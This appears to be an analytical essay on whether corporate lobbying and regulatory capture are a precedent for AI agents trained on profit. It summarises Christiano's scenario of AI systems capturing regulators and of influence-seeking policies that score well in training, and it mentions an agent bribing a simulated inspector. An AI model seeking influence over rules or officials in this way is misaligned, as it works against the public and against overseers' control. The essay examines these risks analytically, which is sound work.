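# Corporate lobbying and regulatory capture as a precedent for AI agents rewarded on profit

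## The claim to be judged and the terms it uses

Lobbying is paid contact with legislators or officials that is meant to change, keep or block a public policy. For example, a manufacturer might have to spread the tax deduction for a new machine over ten years, when taking it all at once would save several million dollars. It hires a Washington lobbying firm, whose staff meet the legislators who write tax law and ask them to change the rule.

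Some writers on AI safety take such behaviour as a precedent. The manufacturer has no interest in politics as such. Its interest in the tax code follows from its interest in profit, and an AI agent (a system that takes many actions in a row towards a goal, with little supervision) might arrive at the same place by the same route if its developers reward it on profit. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

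1. Firms rewarded on profit invest in political influence.
2. They do so because it pays.
3. It pays whatever the firm's business is.
4. AI agents rewarded on profit resemble firms in the respects that matter.

The conclusion is that AI agents rewarded on profit will tend towards influence-seeking without anyone having to ask them. Influence-seeking means acting to change the rules, or the people who make and enforce them, in one's own favour.

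The premise that firms invest in influence is the easiest to check, because US law requires them to report their lobbying. *Empirical Models of Lobbying* (Bombardini and Trebbi, 2019), a review of the economics literature, cites a count in which 766 of 7,646 US public firms, or one in ten, lobbied in 2017. Those 766 had almost four times the sales of the others. The review also reports that 92% of the firms that lobby in one year do so again in the next, which it attributes to the large one-off cost of setting up a political presence. Smaller firms often act through trade associations, so the count understates how many take part. Still, the premise looks safest for big firms with enough at stake to justify the cost of entry. That cost might be much lower for an AI agent that can read a bill and draft its own letters, in which case the corporate rate would underestimate how often such agents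 would lobby.

It is harder to establish whether influence is profitable. The natural measure is benefit per dollar, the value a firm gains from influence divided by what it spent on it. Calculating this requires knowing what the firm would have earned had it stayed out of politics. Large firms lobby more and also earn more for other reasons, so every estimate of returns faces the selection problem, which is the risk of crediting lobbying with gains that would have come anyway. Good evidence for the premise would be a change in a firm's political access that had nothing to do with its business prospects, followed by a change in its profits. A finding of no gain would weaken the argument, because firms might keep lobbying out of habit or because their executives enjoy meeting senators, but an agent trained hard on profit would have no reason to copy them.

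The premise that influence is profitable in any line of business connects the corporate record to instrumental convergence, an older idea in AI safety. An instrumental goal is one pursued because it helps achieve other goals, and instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals will find the same instrumental goals useful, such as power and resources. Evidence that charities, unions and firms in unrelated industries all gain from influence would give the thesis some support from real organisations. If the gains cluster in a few heavily regulated or subsidised trades, the worry about agents seeking influence narrows to agents working in those trades.

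The most direct evidence that agents resemble firms would come from agents trained on profit, in settings where they could influence officials and rules, that then tried to change the rules. The premise would be weaker if corporate influence depends on things an agent lacks, such as the legal right to donate or thousands of employees who vote.

### Christiano's version of the worry

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave an early statement of the worry in *What failure looks like* (2019), a two-part blog post. In Part I, he argues that trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly but poorly for those they cannot. For example, it can lower the number of reported crimes more easily than the number of crimes. Machine learning widens this gap because it can search over a huge number of strategies. People therefore give their systems proxies, which are measurable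 stand-ins for what they care about, and over time the proxies diverge from the real aims.

In Christiano's account, profit is one of the proxies. Corporations will deliver value to consumers "as measured by profit", and eventually this will mostly mean "manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft." A regulator is captured, roughly, when the industry it regulates gets it to serve that industry at the public's expense. For a while people can repair the damage by choosing better proxies and banning the worst abuses. As the system grows more complex, the repairs become too hard for unaided human reasoning, and many optimisers with simple goals work against them.

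Christiano himself makes the comparison with lobbying. He argues that in the short run, the forces that take control away from people will not look very different from corporate lobbying against the public interest, and that people will legitimately disagree about whether AI systems' goals are much worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. The comparison can reassure as well as alarm, since democracies have lived with lobbyists for a long time. Christiano's case for alarm depends on trial and error becoming much more powerful while human oversight does not. His post is a forecast and has no data on how often profit-seeking leads to regulatory capture, which is why the corporate record is worth consulting.

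Part II reverses the relation between profit and influence. In Part I, a system seeks influence because influence raises its score. In Part II, some systems want influence from the start, and they earn a good score because good scores bring them more of it. Training tries out many internal policies and keeps those that perform well, so it would keep these too. Christiano writes "I don't know" about how often training would come across such policies, and gives a reason on each side. Many different goals lead to influence-seeking, while the intended goal is a narrow target. But training changes a model gradually, so it may settle on roughly the right behaviour before influence-seeking is sophisticated enough to raise the model's score.

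Firms are a much better precedent for Part I than for Part II. A company that lobbies for a tax break is using politics to make money, so its lobbying is not evidence that it would give up money for power. "Influence" also has a wider meaning in the post than in studies of lobbying. In the comments, Christiano conceded that the word probably gives people the wrong idea, and he named control of the military as a central example, which no study of tax breaks covers.

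### The tools of influence and their size

Most research on lobbying concerns the United States because of the data available there. Federal law has required detailed disclosure of campaign money since the 1970s and of lobbying since 1995.

Lobbying proper is the largest channel that firms use openly. Lobbyists file a quarterly report for each client, listing the sum paid, the people who did the work and the issues or bills they worked on. Bloomberg Government put the total for 2025 at about $5.3 billion, with filings on taxation up 20% on the year before. The Hilltop (2026) reports that a separate count by OpenSecrets, a research group that tracks money in US politics, passed $5 billion for the first time. Exact totals are hard to establish, partly because, as the Washington Examiner's *The New Golden Age of lobbying* notes, lobbying firms and the companies that lobby both file, so the same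 spending can be counted twice. The law also leaves a good deal of lobbying unreported. According to Bombardini and Trebbi's 2019 review, a person counts as a client's lobbyist only if the work takes more than a fifth of their time and involves more than one contact in the reporting period. Much of the academic evidence dates from when the industry was smaller. Spending was $1.5 billion in 1998 and ran between $3 billion and $3.5 billion a year in the decade before that review.

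Campaign contributions from political action committees (PACs) are far smaller than lobbying spending. A company may not give its own money to a federal candidate, but it can sponsor a PAC that collects donations from its staff and shareholders and passes on limited sums. PACs gave candidates between $200 million and $250 million a year in the decade before the review, less than a tenth of the amount spent on lobbying. The Federal Election Commission's *Statistical Summary of 24-Month Campaign Activity of the 2023-2024 Election Cycle* (2025) reports that PACs of every kind, including super PACs and committees that forward other people's donations, raised about $15.7 billion over two years. Because it covers all these groups, that total is not an update of the older figure.

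A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Super PACs date from 2010, when the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision allowed corporations and unions to pay for election advertising and a lower court lifted the limits on donations to independent groups. That year there were 83 super PACs, which spent $60 million. The FEC's *Summary of PAC Activity* lists 2,052 for 2025. Candidates and outside groups spent close to $12 billion on the 2026 midterm elections, according to an OpenSecrets figure in the Dominican Republic Post's *How US midterms have cost a record $12bn* (2026). Outside groups spent $3.69 billion of this on House and Senate races, according to the count of FEC filings in Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026). *Outside Groups Have Spent Nearly $2 Billion on Campaigns This Election Cycle* (McCreary and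 Mayersohn, 2026) reports that 16 of the 794 groups active by early October accounted for more than half of the outside money at that point.

Firms supply less of this money than one might guess, which matters for the precedent. Common Dreams' *Corporate Political Spending Hits $737 Million in 2026 Midterms* (2026) puts the reported corporate total at $737 million as of late October, $391 million of it from cryptocurrency, online betting and Big Tech. By Semblen's count, the 25 largest individual donors to outside groups gave at least $1.03 billion. Corporations had been free to give for sixteen years, but most large ones held back. Weissman (2026), in *The Corporate Spending Surge*, suggests that they feared provoking the candidates they opposed. If so, a profit-seeker can leave a legal and potent tool of influence unused because using it in public is too risky.

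"Dark money" avoids that cost. Certain nonprofits can spend on elections without naming their donors, as long as politics is not most of what they do, and shell companies can also hide donors. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, traced at least $1.9 billion of dark money in the 2024 federal races, nearly double the record set in 2020. The share that came from firms is unknown. Dark money also flows into other channels. Issue One's *Top super PACs raise nearly $200 million and counting from secret donors* (2026) found that the four main congressional super PACs took $197.7 million from allied dark money groups between January 2025 and June 2026. Adding the channels together would therefore count some dollars twice.

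Hiring former officials and commenting on draft rules are two further tools, and neither has an annual total in dollars. Firms and lobbying companies hire former officials for their knowledge and contacts, and the prospect of such a job may influence officials' decisions while they are still in office. In the sample of lobbyists that Bombardini and Trebbi describe, about 1% were former members of Congress, 2% had worked in the White House and 11% had been aides. US agencies usually publish draft rules for public comment, and a firm's comment can run to many pages of technical detail. A firm may want only a single definition deep inside a regulation, which is partly why researchers find it so hard to measure what lobbying obtains.

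### Exchange, information and wins that leave no trace

Researchers disagree about what passes between a lobbyist and a politician. Economists have mostly modelled lobbying as an exchange in which the firm supplies something of value, such as contributions or a future job, and the politician supplies policy. Political scientists and sociologists more often model it as information. A legislator facing a technical bill knows less than the firms it would affect, so the firms offer expertise and get a hearing in return. The expertise may be real, but the firms are biased, so the legislator has to judge how far to believe them. Exchange is easier to study because money leaves records and advice mostly does not. Bombardini and Trebbi found more empirical work on exchange, but they warn against reading this as a sign that it fits reality better.

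The difference affects what an AI agent could do. To take part in an exchange, an agent needs funds and a legal way to hand them over, or a person willing to do it on the agent's behalf. To supply information, it needs only knowledge and a way to send text. Christiano's post gives an example of this, in which influence-seeking systems make policy recommendations that seem reasonable so that people will consult them more widely. Information can also improve policy. Bombardini and Trebbi say readers will not learn from their review whether lobbying is good or bad, so all four premises could be true and some of the resulting influence could still be harmless or useful.

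Much of what firms win may be invisible in either model. A firm that already benefits from a tariff, a tax exemption or the absence of a safety rule wants the law to stay as it is, so counting only new laws understates its lobbyists' influence. Crediting lobbyists with every bill that fails would greatly overstate their influence, because most bills fail anyway. In a study that the review discusses, 8% of the 538 energy policies proposed in a single two-year Congress became law.

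### What "rewarded on profit" can mean for an AI agent

Developers can train an agent on profit by reinforcement learning. The agent runs a real or simulated business over many steps, setting prices, ordering stock and answering customers. A program then computes a reward, say revenue minus costs, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that the kinds of action that preceded high rewards become more likely. This pushes up the expected total profit over the whole run. A dollar adds the same amount to that total whether it came from a better product or from a relaxed rule. So if the agent writes to an official during training and a licence fee disappears, training will tend to reinforce the letter along with everything else that preceded the gain. That can happen only if the training environment contains an official to write to and a fee that can change. An agent trained only in a simulated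 shop with fixed taxes has had no chance to learn lobbying there, although it may have picked up a general habit of trying whatever raises the reward.

An agent that is only told to make a profit is a different case, because the instruction does not change its weights. Its behavior depends on its earlier training, which will have included a great deal of human writing about business, where lobbying is a familiar tactic, and probably some effort to discourage misconduct. An agent that researchers score on profit in a test is another case. The score is a measurement, and the agent may not be told about it.

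The argument from corporate precedent often fails to distinguish these cases. It fits the agent trained on profit best, because markets also keep what earns money and drop what does not. The cases can overlap, though. A company that tests twenty versions of an agent, deploys the most profitable one and builds the next twenty from it is doing by hand what a training algorithm does automatically. Christiano's post explicitly applies its concern to engineers tweaking an automated company as much as to a training algorithm. Without that kind of selection, if an agent is told to make money and then bribes a simulated inspector, its behavior is evidence about its instructions and earlier training, but only weak evidence about what long training on profit would produce.

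## How to estimate what a dollar of lobbying returns

Whether training on profit would reinforce lobbying depends on how much lobbying adds to profit. Published estimates of the benefit per dollar of lobbying range from a little over $2 to more than $220. Much of the gap comes from how researchers handle the selection problem, which arises because firms choose whether to lobby.

### Dividing the gain by the spending

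The most quoted estimate, from *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures* (Alexander, Mazza and Scholz, 2009), concerns one tax law. In the early 2000s, US companies owed US tax of up to 35% on their foreign profits, but only once they brought the money home. The American Jobs Creation Act of 2004 let them bring it home during a single year and pay tax on only 15% of the sum, which cut the top rate to 5.25%. The law offered an unusual chance to measure what lobbying had won. Tax returns are confidential, so outsiders can rarely tell what a tax break is worth to a given company, but here the whole benefit fell in one year and listed companies reported the amounts in audited accounts.

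They divide the tax that firms saved by what those firms spent on lobbying. A draft of the paper describes 476 firms that disclosed enough to study, 93 of which had lobbied for the tax break. Those 93 brought home $208 billion, saved an estimated $62.5 billion in tax and spent $282.7 million on lobbying. That comes to about $221 saved per $1 spent, or a net return of 22,000%. The University of Kansas, where all three taught, announced the result in *Tax lobbying provides 22,000 percent return to multinational firms, KU researchers find* (2009), and the press reported it widely. According to the announcement, the drug maker Eli Lilly spent $8.52 million on the campaign and saved more than $2 billion.

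The $62.5 billion is probably much too high. It is close to $208 billion times 29.75%, the difference between the old top rate and the new one. That calculation treats every dollar as if it would otherwise have been taxed at the full 35%, but US law gave firms credit for tax they had already paid abroad. Dharmapala, Foley and Forbes (2009), in *Watch What I Do, Not What I Say*, give the example of a firm that earns $100 abroad and pays $20 of foreign tax on it. Normally the firm would owe another $15 when it brought the money home. Under the Act it owed $2.25, so it saved $12.75 rather than $29.75.

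The effect of the credits depends on foreign tax rates. *Return on political investment in the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004* (Chen, Gunny and Ramanna, 2014) reports a median rate of 25.6% for its sample of multinationals. At that rate, the 93 firms would have saved about $17 billion, or $59 per $1 of lobbying. A quarter of the sample paid 11.4% or less, and at 11.4% the saving would have been $42 billion, or $148 per $1. The lower rate may be closer to what the firms paid on this money, because most of it came from low-tax countries or tax havens, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tax Cuts on Repatriation Earnings as Economic Stimulus* (2012).

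Most of the money would also have stayed abroad without the Act. Dharmapala and colleagues show that US multinationals brought home an average of $62 billion a year from 2000 to 2004, $299 billion in 2005 and $91 billion in 2006. A company that left its profits overseas could put off the US tax indefinitely, so the Act largely spared firms a tax they were not about to pay. They gained the use of their own cash at home, which was surely worth less than 35 cents on the dollar. Congress's tax forecasters expected the government to lose only $3.3 billion over ten years, but they made that forecast before they knew how much money firms would bring home. The gain went mainly to shareholders. Dharmapala and colleagues estimate that each extra dollar brought home led to 79 cents of share repurchases and 15 cents of dividends. They found no increase in US investment or jobs, even among the firms that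 had lobbied for the Act by promising one.

Even a perfect measure of the gain would not show how much of it lobbying caused. The 383 firms in the sample that were not among the lobbyists brought home about $90 billion at the same low rate, and dividing their benefit by their lobbying spending would give an infinite return. A firm deciding whether to join a campaign needs to know how much its own money would raise the chance of success, which a ratio of totals does not measure.

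Congress also had its own reasons to act. As Chen and colleagues recount, the World Trade Organization had ruled a US export subsidy illegal, and in March 2004 the European Union began to impose tariffs in response. Repealing the subsidy would save the US Treasury about $50 billion, and in an election year many members wanted to return that money to business. Lobbyists may have decided how the money was returned, but they did not create the opportunity to return it.

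Another problem is that researchers chose this law knowing it had passed. In 2011 Apple, Cisco, Google, Microsoft and others formed a coalition to lobby for a second tax holiday. They spent $760,000 and gave up the next year without winning one, so their return was zero. If nine campaigns of equal cost failed for every one that succeeded, and the successful one returned $220 per dollar, the average return would be $22 per dollar.

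### Regression with an instrument

A regression compares many firms to see whether those that lobby more do better, after allowing for measured differences such as size. *Lobbying and Taxes* (2009) applies this method to all US firms with public accounts. Firms that spent 1% more on lobbying in one year paid effective tax rates 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points lower in the next. Taken literally, this means that a firm could cut its tax rate by 10 to 32 points by raising its lobbying budget by a fifth, which is hard to believe. A firm that plans an aggressive tax strategy may hire lobbyists and clever accountants in the same year, and the estimated effect of lobbying would then include tax savings that the accountants produced.

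Economists try to avoid the selection problem by using an instrument, which is something that changes how much a firm lobbies but has no other link to the outcome they are studying. A lottery that gave some firms a free lobbyist would be ideal. If the winners then paid less tax than the losers, lobbying would be the only plausible reason.

Chen and colleagues used the ideology of each firm's closest ally in Congress as a substitute for a lottery. Their sample was 511 firms with a PAC, overseas operations and at least five years of history before 2003. A firm's closest ally was the member who received the most money from its PAC in 2001–02, and they measured that member's ideology on a standard scale from –1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative). They reasoned that a conservative ally favours lower taxes anyway, so the firm can spend less on persuasion. They used the ideology score and nine financial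 variables to predict how much each firm's political spending rose between 2001–02 and 2003–04, when Congress took up the tax holiday. They then tested whether firms with a larger predicted rise brought home more money.

For the median firm, which had $5.1 billion in assets, an extra $1 million of lobbying was associated with about $404 million more brought home from abroad. After foreign tax credits, this reduced tax by $32.35 million, or about $32 per $1 of lobbying. That is roughly a seventh of the estimate from dividing tax savings by lobbying spending. When Chen and colleagues ran the regression without the instrument, the returns were about twice as high, as one would expect if firms with the most to gain also lobbied the most.

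The $32 estimate comes from the version of the test in which the instrument works worst. Statisticians check an instrument with an F-statistic, which measures how well it predicts the variable it is supposed to affect. Chen and colleagues cite 8.94 as the minimum for a single instrument, but they got only 2.79 for the rise in lobbying spending. An estimate based on such a weak instrument can be badly wrong. The instrument predicts firms' total lobbying spending in 2003–04 much better, with an F-statistic of 39.59. Using that total, the estimated return is $7.21 per $1. Chen and colleagues note that totals can be more informative because they include everything a firm invested in the period, but they report the $32 in their abstract.

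Both figures depend on the finding that firms with more liberal allies brought home more money. A pattern at least this strong would turn up by chance about 8% of the time. It may also reflect where firms are based. The Congressional Research Service reports that drug and computer companies brought home half of the money. Many of them are based in states such as California and New Jersey, which send a lot of liberals to Congress, and firms often give to their local members. The nine control variables do not include industry. If location explains the pattern, the ally's ideology has little to do with what lobbying achieved.

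The estimated return also depends on how much extra spending one considers. Chen and colleagues used the cube root of spending, which makes the first dollars count for far more than later ones. Their formula gives $32 per $1 for an extra $1 million, but about $150 per $1 for an extra $100,000. Like the division method, their comparison cannot show how much lobbying helped get the Act passed, because every firm in the sample faced the same law. It can show at most that firms that lobbied more later made more use of the Act.

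Chen and colleagues call their estimate an upper bound because they count only the increase in spending during 2003–04. Businesses had sought this tax break for years, and firms pay to keep up relations with Congress even when no bill is at stake. If that earlier spending helped, a full accounting would divide the gain by a larger sum, and the return would be less than $32 per dollar. But this addresses only one source of error, and a weak instrument can bias an estimate in either direction.

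### Contests between lobbies

Real lobbying often fails, and often meets opposition. Economists allow for both by treating it as a contest in which every side pays and only one gets its way. The standard formula is the contest function of the economist Gordon Tullock:

p_i = s_i^b / Σ_j s_j^b

Here p_i is the chance that group i wins, and s_i is what it spends. The formula raises each group's spending to the power b, and group i's chance is its share of the total. The exponent b measures how much money matters. If one side spends $2 million and the other $1 million, the bigger spender wins 67% of the time when b is 1 and 59% of the time when b is 0.5. When b is 0, money makes no difference and each side wins half the time.

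In such a model, the benefit of lobbying is the value of the prize times the change in the chance of winning it, which accounts for failed attempts. The model also separates the average return from the return on the last dollar. Suppose two equal rivals compete for $100 million and b is 1. Each does best by spending $25 million and wins half the time, so the expected benefit is $50 million, or $2 for every $1 spent. But if either spent another dollar, its expected winnings would rise by only a dollar. Firms can therefore earn a high average return and still have no reason to spend more.

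Kang (2015), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, adapted this model to Congress. In Tullock's formula a group that lobbies alone is certain to win, which is plainly untrue of legislation. Kang therefore gave each policy a baseline chance π of becoming law with no lobbying at all:

p = (π + F) / (1 + F + A)

F is the combined weight of the supporters' spending, and A is the combined weight of the opponents' spending. Each lobby that spends s adds β × s^γ to its side's total. The exponent γ corresponds to Tullock's b, and β can differ between supporters and opponents. If nobody spends anything, F and A are zero and the chance is π.

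Kang applied the formula to the 538 energy policies that members of Congress proposed in 2007 and 2008. The unit of analysis is a policy rather than a bill because a policy can move from one bill to another. A solar tax credit failed as part of an energy bill and then became law as part of the bank bailout. The players are four coalitions of large companies and trade associations, representing coal, oil and gas, nuclear power, and renewables.

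A simple comparison of pass rates would be a misleading measure of what lobbying achieves. Of the 188 policies on which all four coalitions lobbied, 23% became law, against under 1% of the rest. But policies with lobbying on both sides passed 14% of the time, compared with 8% for those with only supporters lobbying. Since opposition should not help a policy pass, these differences probably arise because lobbies gather around policies that already have a chance.

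To correct for this, Kang modelled the decision to lobby as well as its result. In the model, a coalition enters the contest over a policy only if it expects to gain more than it spends, including a fixed entry cost for things like initial research. It then spends until an extra dollar would bring back only a dollar. Disclosure reports show which policies each coalition lobbied on but not how much it spent on each, only its total spending. Kang therefore estimated π, β, γ and the value of the policies by finding the values that best reproduced the record of laws passed, contests entered and money spent. The estimate of each coalition's gain also accounts for how its rivals would have changed their spending if it had stayed out.

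Lobbying changed a policy's chance of becoming law by an average of only 0.05 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.42. But the average policy was worth more than $500 million to a coalition, so even small changes justified the spending. Average net returns ranged from 137% for renewables to 152% for oil and gas. Kang calculates these by subtracting both the spending and the entry cost from the benefit, then dividing by the spending. The benefit per dollar spent, which is the measure used for the other studies, is therefore between $2.37 and $2.52 after subtracting the entry cost.

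Dividing the total value of the policies by the amount spent on lobbying greatly overstates the return. In *Lobbying can have a small effect on policy enactment* (2015), a summary for general readers, Kang puts the total value of the policies to the major oil companies at over $400 billion and their lobbying spending at $160 million. That is $2,500 of value for each $1 spent. This ratio is about a thousand times the estimated benefit because lobbying had almost no effect on whether the companies got most of that value.

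### What $3 million buys

Kang illustrates the result with a lobby that has no rivals and spends $3 million to raise a policy's chance of enactment by 1.2 percentage points. If the policy is worth $500 million to the lobby, the increase is worth 0.012 × $500 million, or $6 million. The lobby gains $2 for each dollar it spends, a net return of 100%.

The 1.2 points apply only to a lobby that opposes a policy which would otherwise be certain to pass, and the confidence interval includes zero. A lobby that spends $3 million supporting a policy that would otherwise have no chance of passing raises its probability of passing by only 0.05 points. That increase is worth $250,000 on a $500 million policy, so the lobby loses $2.75 million. It would break even only if the policy were worth $6 billion.

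Supporters get a higher return when they spend less. The renewable energy coalition spent an average of $66,000 per policy. That amount from a lone supporter would raise a policy's chance of passing by 0.017 percentage points. On the same $500 million policy, this is worth $85,000, a net return of 29% before the entry cost. Lobbying looks like a good investment in Kang's results partly because the coalitions spend fairly little on any one policy.

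Opponents might get more for their money because a bill has to survive committees, votes in both chambers and the president's signature, and they need to stop it only once. But the size of their advantage depends heavily on the formula, and the advantage disappeared when Kang tried a different one.

Entry costs considerably reduce the return on lobbying. Kang estimates γ at 0.29, so doubling a lobby's spending increases its weight in the contest by only about 22%. When a lobby's effect on the odds is this small, its expected gain is roughly proportional to s^γ, where s is its spending. If it spends until the last dollar returns one dollar, its average benefit is 1/γ, or about $3.50 per $1. Subtracting the spending leaves a net return of nearly 250%, so the entry cost must account for most of the drop to 137–152%. An AI agent with lower entry costs would keep more of the gain.

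The agent would have to know this already, though, because it could hardly learn it by trial and error. A shift of 0.05 percentage points means one extra success in 2,000 attempts. By a standard rule of thumb, it would take several million trials to reliably distinguish an 8.05% chance from an 8% chance. If Kang's estimate is right, training on profit alone would give an agent almost no usable signal that lobbying for a policy pays. An agent that had read about lobbying and could reason about small chances of large gains would be better able to recognize this.

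### Doubts about Kang's model

Bombardini and Trebbi suspect that the model's equations may leave out or distort something important. They find it odd that money has so little effect on the odds even when nobody lobbies on the other side. They also see the average value of over $500 million per policy as a possible warning sign. They still think the paper is useful because its strange results show other researchers where to look.

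Kang has some evidence that the model's policy values are realistic. For 27 of the policies, the bill authorises a specific sum of public money for private companies, averaging $736 million. Most of these sums are grants and loans for renewable energy. In the model, the average value of a policy that directly affects the renewables coalition is $770 million, even though Kang did not use the authorised sums to estimate the model. The model does worse on policies that attracted no lobbying. It predicts that nobody would lobby on about 4% of policies and that 5% of those would become law. In fact, nobody lobbied on 14.5% of policies, and none of those passed.

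A more basic limit is that Kang's method could not have found that lobbying loses money. The model assumes that coalitions lobby only when they expect to come out ahead, so their estimated return has to be positive, and the data determine only its size. Someone who suspects that firms lobby out of habit would reject that assumption, and the results would give them no reason to accept it.

Kang also notes that the estimates cover only one industry and one Congress, and only policies that somebody had already introduced. Lobbyists may achieve far more by helping to write a bill, or by keeping an unwelcome idea from becoming one, than by trying to change a bill's odds later. To check for delayed effects, Kang followed the 493 failed policies through the next two Congresses. Only two became law, and both dealt with oil spills and passed after the Deepwater Horizon disaster in 2010.

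### One large bill

An average over hundreds of mostly obscure policies may be a poor guide to a major bill. The Waxman–Markey bill of 2009 would have capped US greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. It passed the House and died in the Senate the following year. Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying for or against it, according to *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, from the Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago.

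*The social cost of lobbying over climate policy* (Meng and Rode, 2019) improved on Kang's approach by estimating each company's stake separately. While the climate bill was before Congress, people traded prediction-market contracts whose price reflected the odds that it would become law. Meng and Rode compared changes in these odds with changes in companies' share prices to estimate how much each company stood to gain or lose. They then matched the estimates to lobbying records and interpreted the pattern with a contest model.

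They calculate that lobbying cut the bill's chance of becoming law by 13 percentage points, from 55% to 42% in EPIC's account. They put the expected cost to society at $60 billion, or more than $80 for every dollar that companies on both sides spent. Another version of the study, which Rode summarises, gives lower figures of up to 12 points and $45 billion. It also puts a company's average return at more than 400%. That means a benefit of over $5 per dollar if the return is net of the lobbying spending, and over $4 if it is not.

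Meng and Rode agree with Kang that companies expecting to lose from a policy lobby more effectively than those expecting to gain, but they disagree about how much spending changes a bill's chances. By Kang's formula, a single coalition spending the entire $700 million against a bill with a 55% chance of passing would have lowered that chance by about 3 points, or by 7 if four equal coalitions had shared the spending. Both figures overstate the effect, because some of the money supported the bill, yet they are still well below the Waxman–Markey estimate of 13 points. Kang's formula may not hold for sums so far outside its data, or the Waxman–Markey estimate may be too high.

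Nobody can check the 13 points directly, because the bill failed only once and faced many other obstacles. *Political lobbying and climate policy*, from emLab, an environmental economics group at the University of California, Santa Barbara, mentions several. The Democrats lost their filibuster-proof majority in the Senate after Ted Kennedy died, President Obama put health care first, and the Tea Party movement was growing. Meng and Rode estimate how much lobbying lowered the bill's chances, and they do not claim that lobbying alone caused it to fail.

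### Revenue across all listed firms

Huneeus and Kim (2018), in *The Effects of Firms' Lobbying on Resource Misallocation*, studied all listed US firms from 1999 onwards, so they did not have to pick a law already known to have passed. Their instrument was based on committee seats in Congress. They treated a firm as connected to the politicians who represent the area around its headquarters. When one of these politicians joins a committee that handles the kind of bill the firm usually lobbies on, the firm's lobbying should become more productive, and the firm has no say in committee assignments. They found that 10% more lobbying led to 3% more revenue.

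In dollars, this means that a firm with $1 billion in annual sales and $1 million in annual lobbying spending would gain $30 million in sales from another $100,000 of lobbying, or $300 per extra dollar. If the firm kept 5% of those extra sales as profit, its benefit would be $15 per extra dollar.

Using the instrument made the estimated effect about ten times larger than in a plain regression, whereas in the work of Chen and colleagues an instrument halved it. One possible explanation is that firms lobby hardest when they are in trouble, which would hide the benefits in a plain regression. Another, less favourable to the study, is that a senator who gains a seat on the right committee may help local employers whether or not they lobby. Their revenue would then rise with the appointment, and the instrumented regression would wrongly attribute the increase to lobbying.

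Huneeus and Kim also built a model of the whole economy to estimate how much lobbying harms everyone else. Firms that are good at lobbying grow larger than their efficiency justifies, drawing workers and capital away from more efficient firms. In the 2018 draft, they estimated that lobbying reduced US productivity by 22%, a figure that Bombardini and Trebbi repeat in their review. In a later version, a Central Bank of Chile working paper, Huneeus and Kim estimated that eliminating lobbying would raise productivity by only 6%. A revision this large suggests that the result depends heavily on modelling choices.

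*Lobbying, trade, and misallocation* (Choi 2025) likewise combines an instrument with a model of US firms. In Choi's account, exporters lobby more as trade costs fall, because a policy favour is worth more to a firm with a larger market. The paper measures effects on the gains from trade rather than a return per dollar, but the mechanism fits Kang's finding that the value of lobbying comes mainly from how much is at stake.

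### How far the estimates support the premise

Estimates that allow for failed lobbying are the most relevant to the claim that influence pays, which favours Kang and the Waxman–Markey study. Their $2 to $5 per dollar is a more reasonable working figure than $220. But Kang gets a positive return partly by assuming that lobbies know what they are doing. Chen and colleagues and Huneeus and Kim test that premise instead of assuming it, and both studies find that lobbying pays. However, each of their instruments could plausibly be linked to firms' results in ways other than through lobbying. On this evidence, lobbying probably pays for the large firms that choose to do it, but how much is quite uncertain.

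| Study | Method | Benefit per dollar | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander and colleagues | Tax saved divided by lobbying spending | About $220 | Credits lobbying with the whole gain from a law picked because it passed |
| Chen and colleagues | Regression, with an ally's ideology as the instrument | $32 for a rise in spending; $7 for total spending | Instrument barely predicts the rise, and may reflect industry or location |
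| Kang | Contest model of 538 energy policies | $2.37 to $2.52, after entry costs | Assumes that coalitions lobby only when they expect it to pay |
| Meng and Rode | Contest model, with stakes estimated from share prices | More than $4, or more than $5 if the return is net | Covers a single bill whose odds without lobbying nobody observed |
| Huneeus and Kim | Regression, with committee seats as the instrument | No direct figure; 10% more lobbying brings 3% more revenue | Politicians on the right committee may help local firms that do not lobby |

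## Null results and why firms spend so little

Firms spend less on politics than they would be expected to if a dollar of influence reliably returned $220, or even $32, because they would then keep spending more until the returns fell. In 1972 Gordon Tullock, the economist behind the contest formula, asked why there was so little money in US politics. Campaign spending was then about $200 million. At an ordinary rate of return, that could have earned donors $250 million to $300 million, yet hundreds of billions of dollars were at stake in federal spending and regulation. Economists call this mismatch Tullock's puzzle.

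Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003), in *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?*, found the same mismatch three decades later. Candidates, parties and other organisations raised $3 billion for the 2000 elections, while the federal government spent $2 trillion that year. Defence firms and their staff gave $13.2 million, and defence contracts came to about $134 billion. Sugar producers appear to have had the highest return. By one estimate the paper cites, $192,000 of contributions in 1985 preserved a subsidy worth more than $5 billion over five years, which would be about $26,000 for every $1.

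Legal limits do not explain the small sums. A PAC could give a candidate $10,000 per election cycle, but the average corporate PAC contribution was $1,400, and only 4% of all PAC contributions came close to the limit. Two in five Fortune 500 companies had no PAC. Super PACs have since made the limits matter even less. So either the simple division is wrong, or firms do not spend on politics for the return.

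### Votes, charity and other uncounted costs

Dividing the subsidies an industry receives by its PAC contributions is certainly wrong in one respect, because it leaves out most of what the industry offers politicians. Bombardini and Trebbi use US farm subsidies as an example. In 2000 the subsidies came to $22 billion, while agribusiness PACs gave less than $3.7 million in that election cycle, which works out to about $6,000 in subsidies for every $1 contributed.

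But farm interests also bring votes. Bombardini and Trebbi use a model of campaign contributions to estimate that a politician has to spend $200 to $400 on campaigning to win one extra vote. About 4 million voters were farmers or had ties to agribusiness. At $400 each, their votes were worth $1.6 billion to politicians. Dividing the $22 billion by the combined value of the votes and contributions gives about $13.70 per $1.

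The $1.6 billion is what politicians would have had to spend to win as many votes elsewhere as the farm lobby offered, not what the lobby paid. It implies that money made up only about 0.2% of what the lobby had to offer, so an agent with $3.7 million but no voters behind it would be unlikely to get $22 billion.

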